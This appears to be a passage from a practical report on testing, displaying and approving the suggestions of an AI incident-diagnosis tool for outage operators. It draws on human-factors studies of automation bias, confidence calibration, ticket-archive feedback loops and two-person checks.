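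The sample should include incidents for which no useful ticket or runbook existed, since the tool needs to recognise those too. Because the resolution in a ticket may be wrong, an expert should establish the true cause of each incident without seeing the tool's answer. The expert can then estimate how much delay each wrong suggestion would have caused.

Replay can rule out a tool for some types of fault. If operators followed every wrong suggestion and each one added 300 minutes to the outage, the beginner's break-even would be p = 0.81. A tool that scored lower would help only if operators caught some of its errors, and replay gives no evidence that they would.

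After replay, the tool runs silently on live incidents, so nobody on duty sees its suggestions. This reveals problems that replay can miss, such as a log the tool can't access or a suggestion that appears only after the operator has fixed the fault. The organisation also learns how long outages last without the tool, separately for beginners and experienced operators. Reviewers should again decide on the cause before they see the suggestion, so that it can't influence them.

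In the third stage, operators handle simulated incidents on a training system, and testers plant wrong suggestions among the tool's right ones. The most realistic wrong suggestions are ones the tool produced in the first two stages. Testers should choose at random which incidents each operator handles with the tool. Some of the wrong suggestions should concern faults that operators can usually fix alone.

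The nursing experiment at Ohio State University shows why those easy faults matter. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that without AI, participants easily judged some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but consistently got them wrong once they saw its misleading predictions. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

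Morey and colleagues' approach, Joint Activity Testing, measures people and AI together and looks separately at cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. As its developers, they have an interest in promoting it, but their results support separating the cases, since an average would have combined the gains from correct predictions with the losses from misleading ones.

A medium-sized operator could find enough people for such a test. Most of the laboratory's projects over five years had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone.

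Participants in a simulation know that someone is watching and may suspect a trap. They also see more wrong suggestions than they would at work, which may make them more careful. They therefore probably accept a smaller share of wrong suggestions than they would after six months of routine use.

Operators should first use the tool live on systems where a wrong fix is easy to undo, with an experienced colleague available. Salter quotes Long as favouring read-only access for AI during incidents, because access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

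A trial to measure the tool's effect should randomly decide, as each ticket opens, whether the operator gets a suggestion. If operators chose when to use the tool, they might choose it for the easy incidents, and comparing those with the rest would be misleading. For the same reason, an incident assigned to the tool should stay in that group even if the operator ignores the suggestion. Randomised trials of AI assistants in IT are feasible. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports one and cites two earlier trials of Microsoft's security assistant.

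METR's second trial shows what can go wrong in this kind of test. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others started something else while an AI agent was working and then couldn't say how long each task had taken.

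An outage trial would avoid some of these problems. Operators can't hold back an alarm, and the monitoring system can record when the service returns. But an operator without the tool might paste the alarm into a general chatbot, which would make the two groups more alike. The trial should record such use. Operators in both groups also need to know that they may call for help.

### What to measure

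The organisation should define the experience groups before the trial starts, using time on the system or the number of incidents handled on it, and report results separately for each group. Morey and colleagues say studies show that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who benefits from AI or recovers from its mistakes. The radiology results suggest that experience does matter. Because the findings conflict, results for individual operators are also worth keeping.

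Live use gives very little data on how often beginners follow wrong suggestions. Suppose 50 incidents produce ten wrong suggestions, and beginners see four of them and follow three. The true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, so most of the evidence has to come from the simulator.

The organisation should also record how often operators reject correct suggestions, how long they take to notice a wrong fix, and how often they call for help. A fall in calls for help could mean that beginners are solving more incidents alone or that they are trusting the tool when they should ask someone.

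The longest outages need separate attention. *Incident Metrics*, which the software company GitLab uses for its own service, sets a target of under 30 minutes for time to mitigation. It also sets targets of mitigating more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes and reducing the number that take over 60 minutes towards zero. In the example with five routine outages and one unfamiliar one, the average would have met a target of 85 minutes while the unfamiliar outages got longer. A list of every outage over an hour, with the suggestion the operator saw and what they did next, would have revealed the problem.

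### When to stop

The organisation should write the stopping rule before the first live incident, while nobody has a result to defend. Someone who did not choose the tool should apply it. For the water utility, the rule might be to stop immediately if an operator follows a wrong suggestion that endangers someone or damages equipment, or would have done so if a colleague had not stepped in. It might also require a pause after two wrong fixes that each lengthen an outage by more than an hour. These numbers are invented, and a power grid would probably need a stricter limit.

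The rule should also cover parts of the trial. If the tool falls below break-even for unfamiliar faults but helps with routine ones, the organisation can switch it off only for the unfamiliar ones. This works only if someone can tell the two apart early enough, which is difficult when an unfamiliar fault looks routine, as the certificate failure at the pumping stations did.

Good early results don't justify ending the trial and giving the tool to everyone. If 50 live incidents pass without a serious wrong fix, the true rate of such fixes could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 incidents without one. A small utility might never have that many, so it would have to pool its results with other operators or depend more on simulation.

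A change to the tool can make earlier results out of date. Morey and colleagues warn that a patch for one failure can introduce new ones, and that no set of tests will find them all. After a new model version or a large change to the ticket archive, the organisation should repeat the replay and compare the new answers with the old ones before operators see any new suggestions.

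## Maintaining the sources and designing what the operator sees

An organisation that knows how often its tool is wrong, and how often operators follow its wrong suggestions, can try to lower both figures. Better records should make wrong suggestions rarer, and a better screen should help operators notice those that remain. Most of the evidence on records comes from a supercomputing centre's support desk. The evidence on screens comes from online experiments in which people answered factual questions, judged used-car prices or assessed criminal cases, so it may not fully apply to a control room.

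### What a record needs

Every runbook needs an owner, a review date and a note of the equipment it covers. The owner should be a team or a role, since people leave. On the review date, the owner confirms that the steps still work, if possible by trying them on a test system. Equipment can change between reviews, so whoever replaces it should have to update its runbooks before closing the job.

The equipment note should give the model and software version. The tool can then compare each record with the organisation's equipment list and, provided the list is correct, leave out records for equipment no longer in service. At the pumping stations, this would have removed the tickets that recommended a restart.

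A ticket should record separately what the operator did, what happened next and what caused the fault. For example, "Restarted the gateway, alarm cleared after two minutes" is an observation, while "The gateway software had frozen" is a claim about the cause. The ticket should mark a cause as confirmed only if someone can point to evidence such as a log line, and otherwise as suspected or unknown.

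A closed ticket isn't enough evidence that the problem was fixed. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. Of the tickets staff had flagged as complete, 18% weren't resolved. Another 319 tickets were resolved but not flagged. A tool that learned only from flagged tickets would include some unresolved problems and miss some fixes.

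Checking thousands of old tickets would take too long, so it makes sense to start with those the tool retrieves most often or those that recommend dangerous actions. The Argonne team did something similar with failed answers, grouping repeated questions, one of which had come up 33 times, and using the groups as a to-do list.

The owner of a bad record should remove it from the search index but keep a copy with the date and reason for removal, because a later review may need to see what the tool had retrieved. Deleting a wiki page may not remove it from the tool, which may hold the text in its own index, split into several pieces. After removing the record, the owner should repeat the search that found it, in case a near-identical page now comes up instead. Pan and colleagues' system can flag such pages for merging, but they don't report how many it found or whether merging them improved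 the suggestions.

Neither of these projects tested review dates, version notes or withdrawal. The case for them rests on the failures they would have prevented.

### How a wrong fix becomes a precedent

A restart relieves the payment service's memory fault for a few hours. Suppose five old tickets describe the symptom and three of them end in a restart. The tool suggests a restart, the operator carries it out, the alarm clears, and the operator closes the ticket with "restarted service, resolved". That ticket goes into the archive. After ten such incidents, 13 of 15 tickets end in a restart. The share has risen from 60% to 87%, although nobody has learned anything about the cause, and the tool can accurately cite 13 precedents for its next suggestion.

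Inexperienced operators may speed this up because they probably follow more wrong suggestions. If they also paste the tool's wording into their tickets, those tickets match each other more closely in the next search.

The loop can distort test results too. Pan and colleagues compared the tool's suggestions with the guide that the engineer used, which is reasonable while engineers find guides for themselves. Once they choose from the tool's list, the tool could score well just because engineers followed its suggestions.

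To break the loop, the post-incident review has to record the advice as well as the fix.

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact text of the suggestion, its time and the tool's version | People remember advice differently once they know how things turned out |
| The tickets and runbooks behind it | Someone may have to correct or withdraw them |
| What the operator suspected before reading it | Reviewers can see whether it changed the operator's mind |
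| What the operator checked, and whether they followed, altered or rejected the suggestion | A rejected suggestion otherwise leaves no trace |
| Whether the fault came back, and when | A restart that holds for six hours isn't a repair |
| The cause with its evidence, or "unknown" | A guess shouldn't become a precedent |
| Whether the action and the diagnosis were each right | A fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong |

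The tool can fill in the first two rows automatically. Routine incidents seldom get a full review, so the operator needs a short version of the form that takes a minute to complete.

When an operator has followed the tool's suggestion, the archive also shouldn't count the resulting ticket as another precedent until someone has confirmed the cause. In the payment example, the tool would then still cite three restarts out of five, however many times operators had repeated the restart without a confirmed cause.

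Some teams now use AI to write the review itself. In the question-and-answer session that Salter reports, a participant praised AI for sifting the data and building the timeline. The incident specialist John Allspaw asked in reply what data it filters out as unimportant and how it selects events for the timeline. A tool that missed a log line during the outage could easily leave the same line out of the timeline, so a person should write the part of the review that covers the tool's advice.

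### Testing repairs to the sources

When a suggestion is wrong, someone has to find out which part of the system to repair. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues ask whether the passages the tool retrieved were enough to answer the question, and whether the documents contained the answer at all. If the passages were enough, the problem is in the model or its instructions. If they weren't, but the documents contained the answer, the search needs to be improved. If the documents didn't contain it, an expert has to write it. Jiang and colleagues check separately for failed connections to other systems, which is closer to what went wrong at the pumping stations.

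On the test questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the documents, so writing more pages wouldn't have helped with those. An organisation that adds a runbook after every wrong suggestion may be giving a weak search even more to sort through.

They also tested two repairs. Users had been asking about AI coding assistants that the documents didn't cover, so the team drafted a page and its content owner approved it. When they gave the model this page directly, a score measuring how many of the relevant facts the answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same length, the score was 0.060, so the gain came from the page's content, not its length. But only four of the 68 test questions concerned the new page, and the test skipped the search step, which might not have found the page.

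The other repair changed the assistant's instructions because it kept asking users for details it didn't need. On 288 questions, the new instructions cut the number of replies with a clarifying question from 128 to 101 with one model and from 68 to 37 with another. But the number of times the assistant failed to ask when it should have rose from 4 to 9 with the first model and from 17 to 24 with the second. An outage tool with the same side effect might stop asking which model of gateway the operator has.

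The comparison figures for the instruction change come from a rerun of the unchanged system. In these experiments, rerunning the same system changed about a quarter of the individual replies. So if a utility corrects a runbook, retries one old incident and gets a better answer, it can't tell whether the correction made the difference. To find out, it needs to test a set of incidents, including some that the correction shouldn't affect, and run the old version a second time.

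At Argonne, the listed owners of each part of the document collection must approve any changes to it. No change written by the system had yet been approved and put into live use, so these results show only what a repair might achieve for users.

### Explanations and links

Recent experiments give little evidence that showing operators the reasons for a suggestion, as many tools do, helps them spot mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links to sources also made them follow right answers more often, though by less than explanations did, and made them follow wrong answers less often. With either explanations or links, people felt more confident and were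 less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar effect of explanations. They asked 240 people who had some experience with used cars, but were not professional dealers, whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI gave its opinion on each price and was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

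Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. These participants followed more of the correct advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). The effect came from cases where the two assessments agreed, which people took as a sign that the AI was right. Disagreement between the assessments didn't change their decisions.

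The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time with or without agreement, which made agreement uninformative. Outside such an experiment, agreement between independent sources is usually some evidence that they are right. But old tickets may all repeat one early guess, so "eight of ten similar incidents" can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

The share of correct decisions was about 2 percentage points higher among people who saw the separate assessments, because most of the advice was right. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right only 30% of the time, which is realistic for unfamiliar faults, their share would be about 3 points lower than that of people who did not see the assessments. A display that only makes a tool more persuasive therefore does the most harm in incidents where the operator most needs to doubt the tool.

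### Old tickets, rival causes and a test

The links in the factual-question experiment led to outside material that could contradict the answer. A link to an old ticket may only confirm the mistake, since the tickets at the pumping stations did contain the instruction "restart the gateway". The operator also needs the ticket's date and an explanation of why it matters. The label "older than the present gateway" warns a newcomer that the ticket may be out of date, while "14 months old" means little to them.

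The screen should therefore list differences between the old incidents and the present one. None of these experiments tested such a list. In the closest result, from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, which is a small basis for designing a screen. Operators may also ignore the list, like the nursing students who ignored annotated data and followed a red bar. Important differences should probably appear above the suggestion, where they are harder to skip.

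Showing several possible causes makes it more likely that the right one is on the screen. In the test by Pan and colleagues, the top three guides included the right one for 77% of incidents. Showing three guides gave most of the gain from showing five instead of one, so three may be a better number than the five they recommend, at least for a beginner. The suggestions also have to lead to different actions, because three runbooks that all end in a restart give the operator only one option.

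A beginner given a list of possible causes still has to choose between them, and may just pick the first. Adding a test whose result depends on the cause is more useful, such as checking the gateway's connection log in the pumping-station case. The spacecraft simulations support this, since most people who had made all the necessary checks didn't follow the wrong diagnosis, and a screen can list those checks for a beginner. But if the tool has missed the true cause, its test may not show this, so the list of causes also needs a "none of these" entry.

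### Confidence figures and staying silent

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the suggestions marked 70% turn out to be right. In this invented example, an organisation compared 100 suggestions with the causes that experts later confirmed.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
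| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The top group is well calibrated and the other two are overconfident. The simplest correction is to show the actual share instead of the stated one. However, 30 suggestions is a small sample, so the true figure for the middle group could be from about a third to two thirds.

Designers can also use the corrected figures to decide when the tool should give no suggestion. In the earlier calculation for an inexperienced operator, a suggestion needed a 35% chance of being right to break even if a wrong fix added 45 minutes to the outage, and a 78% chance if it added 300. The bottom group's corrected figure is below both thresholds, although its stated 50% is above the lower one. The middle group's corrected figure falls between them, so its suggestions are worth showing if a wrong fix would add 45 minutes but not if it would add 300. Hiding both groups would remove 29 of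 the 35 wrong suggestions, but also 21 of the 65 right ones.

Confidence figures can be well calibrated across a group of suggestions and still mislead operators about some of them. Suppose 50 suggestions are marked 90%, of which 44 concern routine faults and six concern unfamiliar ones. If 42 of the routine suggestions and two of the unfamiliar ones are right, 88% of the group is right, close to the marked figure. But an operator with an unfamiliar fault would see a high, apparently reliable figure for a suggestion that is probably wrong.

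A good confidence figure is also hard to get, and a similarity score can't replace one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable certainty is harder to calculate for language models than for older predictive systems, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones whether or not they are right. At Argonne, an AI judge reviewed why answers had failed and could overrule a set of fixed rules. The results matched the experts in 71% of 45 cases when the judge could always overrule the rules, and in 67% when it could do so only if it reported at least 80% confidence. The difference is only about two cases, but it gives no reason to rely on the model's own figure. The judge's confidence was often highest where it agreed with the rules anyway.

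*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier findings that displaying uncertainty can help people recognise unreliable advice. The study's own participants found written explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or highly confident, so people may like explanations most when they are least likely to question them.

When the tool finds no reliable match, the screen should display a message saying so, with the name of someone to call. A newcomer could take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong.

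### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Another option is to ask operators what they think before the suggestion appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 150 people in Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictional AI also gave a rating, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. One group rated each defendant before seeing the AI's rating, and the other did so afterwards.

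In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. The people who judged first then saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer. After that, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group had accepted the AI's wrong rating (25 of 150 in total). Many of the others must have moved to "medium", which was also wrong.

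Seeing the AI's suggestion first helped when the AI was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it.

A second study with 260 people used nine cases, clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while those who had already seen it put it at 28. Once both groups had seen the advice, about 30% in each got all three misleading cases right. Seeing correct advice first no longer had a clear advantage.

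*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also suggests that having people choose an answer before they see the AI's suggestion gives limited protection against following a wrong one. Its participants did this and still switched to the suggestion in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. They also kept their own wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI was right.

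The participants in the Spanish study weren't judges or lawyers. Agudo and colleagues defend this by citing research in which lay people and professionals responded to such systems in similar ways, but that research concerned the justice system. Lay people may resemble beginners in a control room because both have little experience to draw on. However, the participants weren't dealing with an outage, and the witness statements gave them everything they needed for a correct judgement, while a new technician may not know where to look.

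Asking for the operator's diagnosis first is probably still worthwhile, because it leaves a record of what they thought. If the operator suspects the network and the tool's suggestion points to the gateway, the disagreement is a reason to involve someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend much the same, using the AI as a second opinion and a third party to settle differences. (The next section covers who should approve an action.) The screen could hold back the suggestion until the operator has typed one line, and it should accept "don't know", since a forced guess isn't useful.

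### The time it takes to read

All of these additions take time to read. Beth Adele Long, the other specialist Salter quotes, says evaluating an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes far more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. Responders know which colleagues have been at the company for five years and which are often wrong but never in doubt, and she puts AI in the latter group. This is her experience, not a measurement, but it fits a tool that always writes in the same assured tone.

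The earlier formula gives an idea of how much reading is worthwhile. An extra minute of reading lengthens every outage by a minute, including those where the suggestion is right. If a tool is right 80% of the time and a wrong fix adds five hours, the extra minute saves time overall if it lowers the share of wrong suggestions that operators follow by more than about 2 percentage points. If a wrong fix adds only 45 minutes, the share has to fall by more than about 11 points. Warnings and tests therefore belong on suggestions that could do serious damage, while a harmless suggestion can stay at a single line.

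### One screen, before and after

This is how a suggestion tool might answer the technician at the water utility:

> A frozen gateway process is the most likely cause of the telemetry loss at six pumping stations. The gateway manages all station connections, so stations can't deliver readings when its software stops responding. The pattern closely matches previous incidents, and restarting the gateway resolved eight of ten. A restart clears stale sessions and lets stations reconnect automatically, usually within two minutes. The recommended action is to restart the gateway, then confirm that readings have resumed. Confidence is high (0.93).

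The figure at the end is a similarity score, and most of the text is justification for the restart. The version below is slightly longer, but the technician can act on the first few lines. It gives no confidence figure because the tool has no track record with the new gateway. The line about certificates depends on someone having written a runbook when the utility installed that gateway. Without one, the screen could still show that the equipment has changed and whom to call.

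For example, the operator's screen could open with a warning not to restart the gateway yet, because a restart disconnects the 34 stations that still work, and they may not reconnect. Below the warning, it shows a check that takes about a minute: finding the latest failed attempt in the gateway's connection log. If the entry says "Timed out", the software may have frozen, and the operator should open the restart runbook. If it says "Certificate has expired", the operator should open the certificate runbook. If it says anything else, or the operator can't access the log, they should call the duty network engineer. The screen also shows that the gateway is a newer model than the one in the old tickets, and that the tool cannot read the connection log. It lists its sources as 8 tickets that ended in a restart, the latest 14 months old, and shows that only 2 have a confirmed cause.

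## Checking and approving a suggested fix before acting

The redesigned screen shows a check before the restart, but the technician can still skip it and restart the gateway without anyone else's approval. A short procedure and an approval rule can address both problems. The evidence on such rules comes mostly from laboratory experiments, nuclear plants and hospitals. None of it comes from operators deciding whether to follow an AI tool's suggestion during an outage.

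### A procedure for the operator

An operator under time pressure needs something that fits on a card:

1. State the suspected cause in one sentence.
2. Run one check that could prove it wrong.
3. Write down what the fix should change, and by when.
4. Prepare the way back.
5. Apply the fix to the smallest possible part first.
6. Watch for a set time.
7. If the expected change doesn't come, or anything gets worse, undo the fix if possible, stop and call someone.

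Nobody has tested this exact sequence in the studies discussed here, so the case for it rests on how wrong suggestions do damage.

The second step only helps if one of its possible results would change what the operator does. Suppose the technician at the water utility thinks there is an 80% chance that the gateway has frozen, and checks whether its processor is busy. In this invented example, the processor is busy in 60% of cases when the gateway has frozen and in 50% when something else is wrong. A busy processor raises the probability of a freeze to 83% and an idle one lowers it to 76%, so the technician would restart the gateway either way. Now suppose the technician instead checks the connection log, which shows time-outs in 95% of cases when the gateway has frozen and in 5% of other cases. Time-outs would raise the probability from 80% to 99%, and their absence would lower it to 17%.

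A beginner may not know which check would distinguish between the possible causes, so the runbook or the screen should list one. An operator who still can't find a suitable check should call a colleague.

Writing down the expected effect keeps the operator from counting any small improvement as success. The operator must also watch for a length of time that suits the fault. The memory fault takes hours to reappear after the payment service restarts, so the operator should set an alarm on memory use and leave the cause marked as unconfirmed.

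Some actions, such as a restart that closes working connections, cannot be undone. The operator then needs a recovery plan and has a good reason to ask someone else before acting.

The last step is needed because a tool that has just been wrong will usually offer another suggestion, much as agents in the SREGym test kept trying new repairs. Each failed attempt changes the live system, which makes the original fault harder to find.

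### Who may approve which action

Approval takes time, so an organisation should require it only where a wrong action could do serious damage. The table sorts actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how far the damage could reach. The times in the table are suggestions.

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Reach if it is wrong | Who may approve it | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
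| Read-only query, such as opening a log | Nothing to reverse | Usually none | The operator | Immediate |
| Restart of one unit that has a working spare | Usually | One unit | The operator, after the seven-step procedure's first four steps | 2 minutes |
| Change to shared equipment, such as the gateway | Partly | Everything connected to it | A second person who knows that equipment | 10 minutes |
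| Action on physical plant, such as starting a pump or energising a line | Often not | Equipment, crews and customers | The control-room supervisor, after confirming conditions on site | As long as the safety checks take |

The same command can belong in different rows depending on what it affects. Restarting one of twenty copies of a website is a minor action, while restarting a database that has no spare is a change to shared equipment. Even a query can do harm if it is large and the database is already under heavy load.

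The organisation should decide in advance which row each common action belongs in, since an operator in the middle of an outage will be tempted to choose the more convenient one. An action that nobody has assigned to a row should count as a change to shared equipment. An operator who is new to the system, whatever their job grade, might also need a colleague's agreement to restart a single unit.

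If the approver doesn't answer in time, the operator calls the next person on the list. Silence never counts as approval.

### The pumping-station restart

The technician writes down the tool's diagnosis, "gateway software has frozen", and spends about a minute checking it against the connection log. The latest entry is "certificate has expired", which contradicts the diagnosis, so the technician doesn't restart the gateway.

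The operator now suspects the certificate but has never installed one, and all 40 stations use the gateway, so they call the duty network engineer, who agrees with the diagnosis. They write down that they expect the six missing stations to reconnect within five minutes and the other 34 to keep reporting. The engineer saves the gateway's current settings before changing anything.

If the utility has a standby gateway, the engineer can install the new certificate there and connect one of the six failed stations to it first. Otherwise they need to find out whether the live gateway can load a certificate without restarting. If it can't, even the right fix will disconnect all 40 stations for a few minutes. That outage may be acceptable once the new certificate is in place, but someone should be ready to read the tank levels on site in case the stations don't reconnect.

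After the change, the technician watches the number of connected stations. If it unexpectedly falls below 34, the engineer restores the saved settings and they both stop.

If the log had shown time-outs, the restart might well have been right, but the technician would still have needed the engineer's approval. The call and the preparation might take 15 minutes, far less than the five hours that a wrong restart added in the earlier calculation.

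### Five forms of review

The delays in this table are rough guesses, since none of the studies here measured them during outages. A change board is a group that meets to approve planned changes.

| Form of review | Delay | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 1–2 minutes | The wrong device, a mistyped command, a missing recovery plan | The operator doesn't know what would disprove the diagnosis |
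| Second operator | 2–10 minutes | A reading that the first operator overlooked | Each person assumes that the other has checked |
| Senior sign-off | 5–30 minutes | Past changes to the system, unusual dependencies | The senior person is busy, doesn't know this system or trusts the AI |
| Change board | Hours or days | Clashes with other work, weak plans for reversal | It can't meet during an outage |
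| Automatic limit | Almost none | An action on too many units at once | It covers only dangers that someone foresaw, and may block a correct fix |

High-hazard industries have more precise names for some of these checks. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) collects definitions, several from the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). In a self-check, a worker thinks through the action and its expected result beforehand, then confirms the result. In a peer-check, two people at the same place and time agree that the action is correct and that they have the right component. In independent verification, a second person confirms the equipment's state later, away from the person who changed it.

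Independent verification would come too late for the gateway, because the second person would find the other 34 stations already disconnected. Watson and Sides point out that a check that reveals an error helps only if there is still time to correct it. A peer-check happens early enough, but a colleague could easily confirm that the technician has selected the right gateway and typed the right command without asking whether a restart will help.

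Watson and Sides found no evidence on how effective these checking techniques are, even though safety cases rely on them. Their own evidence comes from a review of checks at a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become superficial. Staff paid little attention, assumed someone else would spot an error, rushed when they felt short of time, or hesitated to question senior colleagues. The review came from a consultancy that had developed its own framework for improving such checks, so it had some interest in finding problems. But Watson and Sides had also found the same problems in research from other industries.

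Sign-off by a senior person adds knowledge only if that person knows the affected system. Amazon reportedly required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, though the company denies it. Sign-off also doesn't remove automation bias, which affected even very experienced mammogram readers in an experiment that Sánchez describes.

### Whether a second person catches more errors

A second reviewer should help a lot if the two work independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if each person finds a fault 70% of the time, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.7)², or 91%. A third person would raise it to 97.3%.

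Two people who review the same AI answer aren't independent checks, because the answer can mislead them both. Suppose that 20% of wrong answers are convincing enough to mislead every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest. One reviewer would catch 70% of all errors, and two would catch only 79%. Adding more reviewers could not raise that above 80%.

The classic experiment on this point is a flight simulation in which 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the study, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. The students steered with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. An automated aid announced what to do. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

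Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or the map. Crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals.

Telling people to verify the instructions didn't clearly help either. One group learned in training that they *must* verify, and half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither measure had a significant effect. Crews followed fewer wrong instructions only when their training also explained commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.31 among those told only that they must verify and 3.84 among those with ordinary training. (The next section takes up training.)

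The study is weaker evidence against asking a colleague than it may seem. Only the "pilot" in each pair could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" did multiplication problems as well as watching the screen. A network engineer called about one restart can give it their full attention. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the second person. Skitka mentions a related simulation in which professional pilots working in pairs showed automation bias, but that simulation had no pilots working alone for comparison.

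Pairs may do badly because people put less effort into shared tasks, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. People who shared the checking and expected only the team's result to count checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. A pair together found no more failures than one person alone. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

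Cymek's own experiments, in which people searched images for rare targets, are more favourable to pairs. In the first, the members of each pair searched without seeing each other's results. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

In the second experiment, one group received images with marks that supposedly came from an earlier inspector. These second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the experiment, when the supposed colleague missed all nine targets. The second inspectors then found about three of the nine, roughly as many as people working alone. Cymek combined their results with those of the first inspectors and found that pairs again did better, finding 67% of the targets. But that comparison comes from the part without marks, so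 it shows how people perform when a trusted colleague misses something, not when the colleague marks the wrong place.

When the suggested diagnosis in an outage is wrong, the colleague asked to check it has usually seen it before looking at the problem. Two people searching an image tend to miss different targets, so they find more together, but a confident wrong diagnosis pushes both reviewers toward the same error. Cymek also describes two quality-control experiments in a simulated chemical plant. The second person checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but there was no sign of this when they couldn't. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

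It is worth having a second person review the fix if they look at the readings before they see the AI's suggestion. A technician could tell the reviewing engineer, "Six of 40 stations stopped reporting after midnight, and the rest are fine. What would you check?" If the technician instead says, "The tool suggests restarting the gateway. Is that all right?", the engineer starts from the tool's diagnosis. The approval form should likewise show the live readings first, and the suggestion only after the approver has named a likely cause.

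### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after a long run of harmless ones. Nobody seems to have measured it among operators who approve AI suggestions, but related work makes it plausible. At the nuclear operator that Watson and Sides reviewed, the superficial two-person checks also led staff to take safety-critical checks in general less seriously. This suggests that unnecessary approvals could make the important ones less effective.

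A person who approves an AI's suggestion is also in much the same position as an inspector who works after a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people look for defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers expect motivation to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but they still want to test this with skilled workers on the job.

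The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose the AI suggests 20 actions on a busy night, and each takes three minutes to examine. Examining them all would take an hour. If 17 are queries or restarts of single units with spares, the rules in the table require approval for only the other three. The approver can then examine those three properly and is woken less often.

The evidence is mixed on whether making approvers personally responsible leads them to check AI suggestions more carefully. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their responsibility for the decision did not. The paper also cites an earlier flight simulation in which responsibility for performance or accuracy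 reduced automation bias. Requiring a person to sign off on a fix may make little difference unless they later learn which of their decisions were wrong.

Organisations can check approval records for signs of fatigue. If someone approves almost every gateway change within ten seconds, they can't have read the connection log. Airports go further and insert false images of weapons into baggage scans, because screeners often miss things they rarely see. A utility could similarly send approvers an occasional wrong request, but only during quiet periods and only if the system blocks the action whatever they answer.

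Senior staff may be the scarcest resource for checking suggested fixes. Watson and Sides cite hospital research in which some staff saw double-checking as a burden because they had to find another person during a busy shift. None of the studies here measured how much AI suggestions add to senior engineers' workload, so an organisation should record how many requests each engineer receives, how many come at night and how long they take. Beth Adele Long, one of the incident specialists Salter quotes, would like AI to help find the right expert to call and flag anyone who has worked on an incident for too long. This would spread the work without giving the AI any control over the system.

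### Whether the tool should be able to act

Long favours read-only access for AI during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial situations but dropped it. She says incidents are confusing enough without having to undo a bizarre decision that an AI made at machine speed.

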